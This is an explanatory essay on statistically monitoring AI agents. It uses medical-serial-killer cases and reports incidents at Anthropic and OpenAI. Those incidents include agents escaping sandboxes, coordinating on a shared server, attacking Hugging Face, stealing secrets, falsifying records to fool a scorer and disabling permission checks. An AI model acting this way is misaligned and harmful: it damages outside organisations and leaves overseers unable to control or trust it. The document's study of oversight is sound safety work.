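Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on the first search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents involving six runs, four of which had attacked the same company. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

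To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the agent missed a set from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system after trying and failing to abandon its task. The first search seems to have gone wrong in choosing which transcripts to examine, rather than in judging them.

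The search of about 481 million transcripts came next. It covered all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and helper agents. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Those four incidents involved seven runs in total, so 1,000 random audits would have had roughly a one in 69,000 chance of including any of those runs.

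Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but limited check, because a search that missed them would have been obviously inadequate, but a search with a 50% chance of spotting each one would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would detect a different kind of misconduct. The first stage could have screened out an agent that sabotaged a program without leaving any sign of internet access.

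The clean result also applied only to serious cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed milder ones, including a false tip about a homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to the Philadelphia police. Engadget traces these discoveries to the transcript review that began in July. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company found them in late September and considered them less severe than some of its earlier incidents. According to the police department's account in Southern, the police received the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. These cases do not contradict the September result, but that result did not mean that Claude had done nothing else wrong on the internet.

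Auditors cannot search runs that nobody recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee, whose AI use Anthropic was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched helpers with their permission checks off, and one helper deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the helpers from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

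With a random sample, a developer can at least calculate how common misbehaviour could be despite a clean result. If 1,000 random audits find nothing, and auditors recognise every bad trajectory they read, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows for almost 3,000 bad trajectories in a million. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean audits.

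### The cost of continuous monitoring

A funnel saves money because few trajectories reach the expensive stages. Suppose the cheap monitor costs one cent per trajectory, the more expensive one a dollar, and a human audit $100. In the earlier example of a million trajectories, the three stages would cost about $10,000, $10,000 and $28,000, or roughly $600 for each bad trajectory that the human auditors find. Human audits of all one million would cost $100 million.

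OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the overhead varies a good deal between workloads. The figure concerns internal research, according to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Much of the expense comes from wider coverage. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it thought carried the most risk. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. The alternative, investigating after an attack, is also expensive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for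 two weeks and announces*, cites experts' estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Researchers are trying to get most of the benefit of continuous auditing with fewer audits. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that build on one another's work, so that one agent's error can spread. Its scheduler has a fixed number of audits for each round. It weights each output by the time since the agent that produced it was last audited, multiplied by the number of outputs an error in it could affect, including the output itself. It then places audits where they will most reduce the unchecked work flowing into later steps.

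On one set of coordination tasks, corrupted agents cut the group's average score from 0.82 to 0.44. BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82, using about 54,500 tokens per task. A method with much heavier auditing scored 0.84 and used 65,800. Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues report that BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than heavy auditing. But on the coordination tasks it still used about twice as many as the 26,700 the same groups used with no attack and no auditing. The audit schedule also follows a fixed formula, so an agent that knew the formula and the records could work out when to expect an audit. This matters more for a scheming agent than for accidental errors, which the method also covers.

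Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used simple rules to decide when to call a language-model auditor. Some rules matched a single action, while others matched a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule fired, the auditor read the preceding record and decided whether to let the action go ahead. The language model behind the auditor also revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. The system kept a revision only if it improved a score that rewarded detection and penalised false alarms and token use.

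The researchers then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work, 81 of them unsafe.

| What the auditor reads | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

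The improved gate saved 69% of the tokens and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. In five of the ten runs that only full auditing caught, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks identified in the record only by number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked on. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

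The detection rate should be discounted somewhat. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filters sometimes blocked it from reading a harmful record. Zhang and colleagues counted each of these cases as a detection, which accounts for 14 of the improved system's 59 detections. That is a sensible policy for an overseer, but these detections reflect the filters more than the auditor's judgement. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

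More than half of the test runs were unsafe, but real misbehaviour is rare. If 100 runs in a million were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 73 correct flags and 59,000 false ones. A developer could use the system to block actions that are easy to retry, or as an early filter before further checks, but people could not investigate everything it flagged.

The auditor could call an action benign, suspicious or malicious, and the system flagged a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. Counting suspicious verdicts added eight detections and one false alarm on the test runs, but two detections and five false alarms on a separate set of validation runs.

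## Adding up weak signals

A rule that flags a run after three suspicious verdicts gives every verdict the same weight. It doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is, how long the run was, or how often an innocent agent would get the same verdict. Statisticians have better ways of adding up weak evidence, including several for evidence that arrives one piece at a time.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

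An overseer wants to know how probable it is that an agent is misbehaving, given a signal. What she can measure, at least in principle, is the reverse: how probable the signal is from a misbehaving agent and from an innocent one. Bayes' rule connects the two. Write B for a misbehaving agent, G for an innocent one, s for the signal, and P(B | s) for the probability of B given s. Then

P(B | s) = P(B) × P(s | B) / P(s)

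P(G | s) = P(G) × P(s | G) / P(s).

Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(s), the overall probability of the signal, and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds, P(B)/P(G), come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio, P(s | B)/P(s | G), is how many times more probable the signal is if the agent is misbehaving than if it is not. If another signal is independent of this one among both misbehaving and innocent agents, the overseer multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio as well.

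Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and each signal is three times as likely in a bad run as in a good one. One signal raises the probability of misbehaviour from 0.1% to 0.3%, which hardly merits attention. Six independent signals multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raise the probability to about 42%. Ten such signals multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the probability to about 98%.

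Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the suspicion rule, a signal's weight is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 3 has a weight of about 1.1, and a ratio of one third, which points towards innocence, has a weight of about −1.1.

### Quiet steps

Suppose a monitor checks every step of a run, and a misbehaving agent sets it off on 3% of steps and an innocent one on 1%. If the steps are independent, three signals in a run of 100 steps are about 3.7 times as likely from a misbehaving agent as from an innocent one. Multiplying 3 × 3 × 3 gives a ratio of 27, which is too high because it ignores the 97 steps without a signal, which are evidence of innocence.

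But the other 97 steps were quiet, and a quiet step is slightly more probable from an innocent agent (99%) than from a misbehaving one (97%). Each quiet step therefore has a ratio of 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. That is almost nothing for one step, but 97 of them multiply to about 0.14, so the ratio for the whole run is

3³ × (0.97/0.99)⁹⁷ ≈ 3.7.

With a prior of one in 1,000, the probability of misbehaviour is then about 0.4%, whereas a ratio of 27 would have given 2.6%. At these rates, about 54 quiet steps cancel one signal. A run with one signal in 100 steps has a ratio of about 0.4, which is mild evidence of innocence even though the monitor flagged something. An overseer who keeps only the flagged steps cannot do this calculation.

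The calculation assumes that any misbehaviour happens at a steady rate. On that assumption, ten signals in 1,000 steps would count overwhelmingly in the agent's favour, because a misbehaving agent that sets off the monitor on 3% of steps should have produced about 30. But an agent that worked honestly for 990 steps and then misbehaved for ten would also produce about ten signals.

### Wald's two boundaries

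The overseer also needs a rule for when she has enough evidence to decide. The statistician Abraham Wald published one in 1945, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In his sequential probability ratio test, she updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and keeps watching as long as it stays between two boundaries. She concludes that the agent is misbehaving if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, A, and that the agent is innocent if it falls to the lower boundary, B.

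The boundaries depend on the error rates she will accept. Call the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β. When the ratio reaches the upper boundary, A, the evidence is at least A times as probable from a misbehaving agent as from an innocent one, so misbehaving agents must cross that boundary at least A times as often. They cross it with probability 1 − β and innocent agents with probability α, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. By the same reasoning, the lower boundary must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald used these limits as the boundaries, which is slightly inexact because the ratio usually jumps a little past them.

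For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper boundary is 0.9/0.001 = 900 and the lower one is 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1. With the monitor above, an agent that never sets it off reaches the lower boundary after 113 steps. On average, the test takes roughly 250 steps to clear an innocent agent and 450 to flag a misbehaving one. A test with a fixed number of steps would need a little over 800 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

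The boundaries don't account for the base rate. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a run with a ratio of 900 has about a 47% chance of being bad. Of a million runs, the test would flag about 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and about 1,000 of the 999,000 others. Whether 47% justifies stopping an agent depends on how much harm would come from stopping a good run and from missing a bad one.

### Watching for a change in behaviour

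Wald's test ends with a verdict, but an agent correctly cleared after 250 steps may misbehave later, perhaps because it finds a password or receives a new instruction. Continuing the same total doesn't work well. After 10,000 innocent steps, the sum of the weights in the example would be around −92, and if the agent then began misbehaving, it would take about 7,000 more steps just to bring the sum back to zero.

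The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. If w is the weight of the latest step, then

new total = max(0, old total + w),

and the overseer raises the alarm when the total reaches a fixed level. Good behaviour can cancel earlier suspicion, but an agent cannot build up credit to spend later. If the alarm level is 6.8, the logarithm of 900, the test catches the change after around 500 steps, however long the agent had behaved well before.

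The drawback is that every innocent agent will set off the alarm if it runs for long enough. Designers of these tests therefore use the average time between false alarms instead of a single false-alarm rate. In the example, that average is well over 100,000 steps, so a developer whose agents took ten million steps a day would still get dozens of false alarms daily.

### Harold Shipman's patients

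Harold Shipman was an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry later listed 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, mostly older women. Many of them saw no other doctor, and no single death had looked unusual enough for anyone to stop him.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) re-examines the deaths of Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. The test compared the number of deaths with the expected number. With reasonable thresholds, it would have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group.

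The earlier date is now the better known. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out that it was 13 years before Shipman's arrest, but that detection was only theoretical because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors. Even an alarm at the end of 1985 would have come after more than 60 killings, since the woman the inquiry counted as his 65th victim died in January 1986.

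The Shipman inquiry asked researchers at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring could work. They applied a cumulative sum test to deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Shipman and 11 other doctors crossed the alarm level. Thomas reports in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that Shipman had about ten more patient deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s and nearly 40 more in 1998. Investigators found that the other 11 had many deaths in care homes, which probably explained their high rates.

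If the same share of innocent doctors had crossed the line among the roughly 27,000 in England and Wales, there would have been about 300 false alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the method as a screening tool to start a cautious investigation, not to accuse anyone.

The researchers found it difficult to decide what an ordinary death rate was. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, and the data contained little about how ill the patients were. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes the same problem in surgery, where a fair comparison has to allow for each patient's condition before the operation. Overseers would need a similar adjustment for agents. An agent given the hardest jobs will meet more errors, refusals and blocked connections than one that formats spreadsheets, so a monitor will probably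 flag it more often.

Statistics alone would not have convicted Shipman. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes how police first investigated him in 1998 after other doctors noticed how many of his patients were dying, but found too little evidence to charge him. They then learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour. Further investigation showed that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their records to make them look ill.

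### Looking as often as you like

Many scientists measure evidence with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing unusual is going on. A p-value is normally valid only if the researcher decides beforehand when to check it. If she checks after every observation and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, she will eventually get a p-value that low even if nothing unusual is going on.

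The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, but it remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. An overseer of AI agents can hardly avoid doing the same, since the point of live monitoring is to check after every step.

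An e-process is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the overseer checks it. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet. The overseer starts with £1 and, before each step, bets that the agent is misbehaving, at odds that would be fair if it were innocent. With the monitor from the earlier example, she could bet all her money each time, tripling it if the next step gives a signal and keeping 98% of it if not. An innocent agent gives a signal on 1% of steps, so on average each bet would return 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 times her stake, which is almost exactly what she put in. If she keeps winning, the agent is probably misbehaving.

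By a theorem called Ville's inequality, if the agent is innocent, the chance that her £1 ever grows to £1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long she plays or why she stops. She can therefore check her total after every step, act if it reaches £1,000, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% for that agent.

When she knows exactly how innocent and misbehaving agents act, her best bet is the likelihood ratio, and the e-process works much like Wald's test with only the upper threshold. The e-process is more useful when she knows only how innocent agents act. She can then guess what misbehaviour looks like and revise the guess as she goes. A bad guess will slow detection, but the limit on false alarms will still hold.

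*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies this approach to companies that sell access to AI models. These companies usually charge by the token, and the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way, so a dishonest company could overcharge by reporting more tokens than its model produced. To test for this, an outside auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average for the text of each answer, and subtracts that estimate from the number reported. If the difference is E, she multiplies her running total by 1 + λE, where λ sets the size of the bet. If the company is honest, the differences average zero, so the total doesn't tend to grow. She flags the company when the total passes 20, which limits the chance of flagging an honest company to 5%.

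Velasco and colleagues tried this on simulated companies serving three small models. They audited each honest company 150 times, looking at up to 100 answers each time, and never flagged one. They caught the dishonest ones within about 70 answers, and sooner when the overcharging was worse.

The auditor had a large advantage over someone overseeing an agent, because she could use the model's token probabilities to calculate what honest reporting looks like. An overseer has to estimate from past runs how often an innocent agent will retry a blocked command, and Ville's inequality limits her chance of a false alarm only if that estimate is right.

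### How the sum goes wrong

The most common problem is probably that the signals aren't independent. If the ten signals that produced a probability of 98% all came from monitors reacting to the same odd sentence in the agent's reasoning, they count as one signal, and the probability is about 0.3%.

Signals are usually only partly dependent, so the overseer should ask how much more probable each new signal is if the agent is misbehaving than if it is innocent, given the signals she already has. Suppose that once one monitor has flagged a run, each of the others flags it 90% of the time if the agent is misbehaving and 80% of the time if it is innocent. Each further flag then has a ratio of 1.125, and all ten flags together have a ratio of 8.7, which gives a probability of misbehaviour of about 0.9%. An e-process has the same problem, because each bet must be fair given everything that has already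 happened. Overseers will rarely have figures like these, so a cautious overseer might group the signals that could share a cause and count each group once.

Testing many agents creates more chances for a false alarm, as does testing one agent repeatedly. An e-process limits the chance of a false alarm for each innocent agent, but an overseer who tests 10,000 innocent agents separately, with a limit of 0.1% for each, should still expect up to ten false alarms. The Imperial College team faced this problem with its 1,009 doctors, and chose its alarm level partly by estimating what share of the alarms would be false.

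A subtler mistake is to choose the signals after reading the run. A reviewer might be ready to flag any of 200 kinds of odd behaviour, each with a 3% chance of appearing in an innocent run and a 9% chance in a bad one. An innocent run would then contain six of them on average, and a bad run about 18. If the reviewer starts from a 1 in 1,000 probability of misbehaviour and counts only the six behaviours he saw, giving each a likelihood ratio of 3, he will raise that probability to 42%. He would have said much the same about most other innocent runs. If he also counts the 194 behaviours that did not appear, the evidence strongly favours innocence.

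He can avoid this by writing his list before he opens the trajectory. If he then notices something not on the list, he can look for it in other runs. He does not have to plan everything in advance, though. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops e-processes for auditors who choose each test case in light of the previous results and stop when they like. The auditor only has to place each bet before seeing the result. The method looks for kinds of input on which a system performs badly, and it sometimes reached a statistically sound conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

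Nobody knows the likelihood ratios for a new model. There may be no confirmed bad runs to estimate them from, and an older model's innocent runs may be a poor guide to how the new one behaves. Small errors in the ratios matter a great deal because they multiply across signals. The table shows the probability of misbehaviour after several independent signals, again starting from one in 1,000.

| True ratio of each signal | After six signals | After ten signals |
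|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 98% |
| 2 | 6% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An overseer who believes that each ratio is 3 when it is really 1.5 will be nearly certain of something that is probably false.

Audits of AI services show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test for whether a service has secretly substituted a different model. The test asks the service for random numbers and compares its answers with those of the advertised model. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate, depending on the question, was 5% to 8% with four answers per audit and 12% to 18% with 32. The rate rose because an error in the baseline that hardly matters for one answer builds up over many.

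Honest companies run the same model in many legitimate ways, which creates a related difficulty. To deal with it, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, set their alarm level using a range of legitimate configurations, and they met their false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest services they tested. Similarly, the overseer of an agent could measure each signal on innocent runs across many tasks and tools before relying on it. This would improve her estimate for innocent agents, but she would still not know how misbehaving ones act, and she would need some other reason to believe that the runs she measured were innocent.

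An overseer who leaves out an explanation can reach the wrong conclusion even from independent signals with known ratios. The calculations so far have compared a misbehaving agent only with an ordinary innocent one. Suppose that in one run in 50 the agent is innocent but has a broken tool, which makes each signal as probable as misbehaviour would. Ten signals make both explanations 59,049 times more probable relative to an ordinary run, but a broken tool remains 20 times as probable as misbehaviour. The probability of misbehaviour is therefore about 4.8%, or one in 21. Further signals of the same kind cannot raise it above that, so the overseer would learn more from checking the tool.

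Hospitals have faced this problem. Green and colleagues describe a cluster of deaths on a newborn ward in Toronto that investigators first associated with a nurse. They later discovered that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused the deaths. On a ward in England, a statistician worked out the date deaths began to rise, and a doctor recognised it as the day the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula.

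### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, involved almost all of these mistakes. Her colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality when a child in her care died suddenly. The hospital immediately called the death unexpected, then identified eight earlier deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. Investigators went on to look for more at other places she had worked. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) recounts that a court in The Hague sentenced her to life imprisonment on 24 March 2003.

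An expert had told the court that the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents was one in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, set out the figures he used:

| | Children's hospital | Red Cross ward 41 | Red Cross ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
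| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

If incidents had been spread evenly over the shifts, she would have been present at about three. She was present at 14, and the difference needed an explanation.

The expert calculated a p-value for each of three wards and multiplied them together. This is not a valid way to combine p-values, and it makes anyone who has worked on several wards look more suspicious. A nurse who worked on 20 wards, with an unremarkable p-value of 50% on each, would get a combined figure of about one in a million. When Gill and colleagues pooled the wards instead, they got one in 3.8 million.

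That figure still assumes that every nurse is equally likely to have an incident on any shift. Gill and colleagues doubted this, partly because an event becomes an incident only if the nurse decides to call a doctor. When they let the rate vary between nurses, the chance of 14 or more incidents rose to one in 49. Their model allows for a lot of variation, since in two out of three pairs of nurses, one would have at least twice the other's rate. One in 49 is better read as a sign of how sensitive the original number was to its assumptions than as the correct answer.

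The expert knew that the hospital had picked de Berk out after looking at the data. He tried to correct for this by multiplying the p-value for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, but made no such correction for the other two wards. He also assumed that the children's ward was having an unusual number of incidents. There had been none the year before, but there had been even more the year before that, when the ward had a different name. The hospital's director had not told the investigators about those earlier incidents.

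The data were unreliable too. Investigators relied heavily on the memories of people who knew whom they suspected, and they discarded incidents outside her shifts. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts said they had classed an incident as suspicious because she was present, and her presence at the suspicious incidents then became the evidence against her.

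Green and colleagues use an invented example to show how much suspicion of a person can distort a count of suspicious events. Deaths on a ward double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a new nurse. Fair-minded experts would call 10% of the deaths suspicious, or 10 before she arrived and 20 after. If suspicion of the nurse leads them to call 5% suspicious before and 15% after, they will count 5 and 30, and her arrival will seem to have increased suspicious deaths sixfold.

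Even if the figure of one in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the probability of so many incidents if only chance were at work, not the probability that she was innocent. To assess her guilt, the court would also have needed to know how probable the same incidents were if she was a murderer, and how common murderous nurses are. Green and colleagues put the prior odds of a medical professional killing patients at around one in millions. With odds that low, coincidence could still be the more likely explanation for a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance.

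Another possibility, besides chance and murder, was that de Berk's work had put her near more deaths. Her superiors considered her an excellent nurse, and she had quickly qualified for more difficult work. At about the same time, the hospital had begun moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

In 2004, an appeal court convicted the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders. The court said it no longer relied on the earlier statistical calculation, but its reasoning still depended on how improbable the events seemed. The other evidence was weak. There were disputed signs of poisoning in two patients, and a diary in which she had mentioned "a very great secret" and a "compulsion". Statisticians and others campaigned for a review, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

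The altered wills and records in Shipman's case would have been damning whatever the death count, but in de Berk's case the count affected how people read the other evidence. To prevent this, Green and colleagues recommend withholding facts that could bias experts' judgement, such as who was on duty. Developers can easily do the same with agents by mixing steps from a suspected run with steps from ordinary ones and asking reviewers to score them without knowing which run each step came from.

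## The early signals before the Hugging Face attack

Over about six weeks in 2026, OpenAI staff came across several signs that agents were getting around their restrictions, but nobody considered them together, and on 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. This was the opposite of the problem in the Lucia de Berk case, where investigators added up incidents that were poor evidence against her.

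The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran each agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. But the agents could all reach Artifactory, an internal OpenAI server that supplied them with software packages.

### May and June

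OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first stray file that an agent left on Artifactory to 20 April. Nobody could have concluded much from that file. The first message came on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a data file it could not reach, guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have it, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given them all a shared login for fetching packages, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

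Also on 13 May, an agent in the same training experiment, which did have internet access, used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for the missing file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found signs that agents had also taken over two users' accounts that day and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test for a way in. He found no evidence that they succeeded. OpenAI's records might have revealed this activity in May, but there is no sign that anyone at the company noticed it then.

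By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sign that OpenAI staff are known to have noticed. OpenAI has not said which team saw it or what the team did next.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the transcript of the agent believed to have done this first. The same transcript shows the agent discovering a message board, so anyone who had read that one transcript would have learned about both.

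The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why, but scanning a network may have looked normal for agents taking a hacking test.

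### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July and opened a security incident after finding an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken control of the server as an administrator. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' logins, closed the route to administrator control and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. On 7 July, OpenAI allowed its cybersecurity evaluations to resume.

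By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new board. On 10 July, one of them posted 14 working Hugging Face logins there. Early on 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on the servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert, about unusual activity involving accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging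 Face only on 20 July.

### Why nobody put the signals together

The evidence was spread among different people. One team had seen the board in late May, and the responders to the 27 June alert had identified it again. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Each group judged the evidence it had, and a brief network scan or a single odd message is easy to explain away.

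The 5 July response also treated the takeover as a security fault. The responders found the way in and closed it, which was sensible but left the model unchanged. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the second board ran on a model trained during the weeks when the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. The company later found that during one of that model's training runs, agents had probed their surroundings and shared data without permission increasingly often, and that training had sometimes rewarded the probing. Repairing a server could not undo the effects of that training. The second board appeared within about a day of the restart.

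If the responders had investigated the agent behind the takeover as well as the server, they would have asked which agent it was, what it had been told and what it wrote at the time. That would probably have led them to the 26 June transcript, in which the agent noticed that it had administrator's powers and proposed creating an administrator account for itself. This comes close to a catch, because ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness in the target program. An overseer following the catch rule could therefore have stepped in six days before the breach, without relying on accumulated suspicion.

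OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees had emailed executives months before the attack to say that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously but needs to move faster.

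A monitor that kept a separate total for each run would not have connected the signals either, because the first notes came from training runs and the takeover came from an evaluation weeks later. Both involved the same server, so an overseer would have had to total suspicious events by shared resource, or perhaps by model family.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it restarted ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

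The trouble usually began when an agent could not solve a task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

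Many agents knowingly overstepped. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then carried on. Others read the board and refused to take part. This is strong evidence that agents deliberately did forbidden things, but there is much less evidence that they had a hidden goal. They were trying to pass the test or help other agents pass it, and Wijk and colleagues rarely saw them try to deceive people.

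The agents tried to deceive the scorer, which affects how far an investigator can trust a trajectory. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents made the record show a false result for an action. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI chose the scope of their work, which excluded the May training runs and the quality of OpenAI's response. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The account of who saw what in May and June therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's statements. The investigators also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they marked.

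The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The main counts are fairly reliable, because the investigators could check them against the board's records. Their account of the agents' motives relies more on the AI's analysis.

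Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company that built the model decided who investigated it and what the investigators saw. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris thinks the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which was also out of scope, probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity.

### Would adding up the signals have worked?

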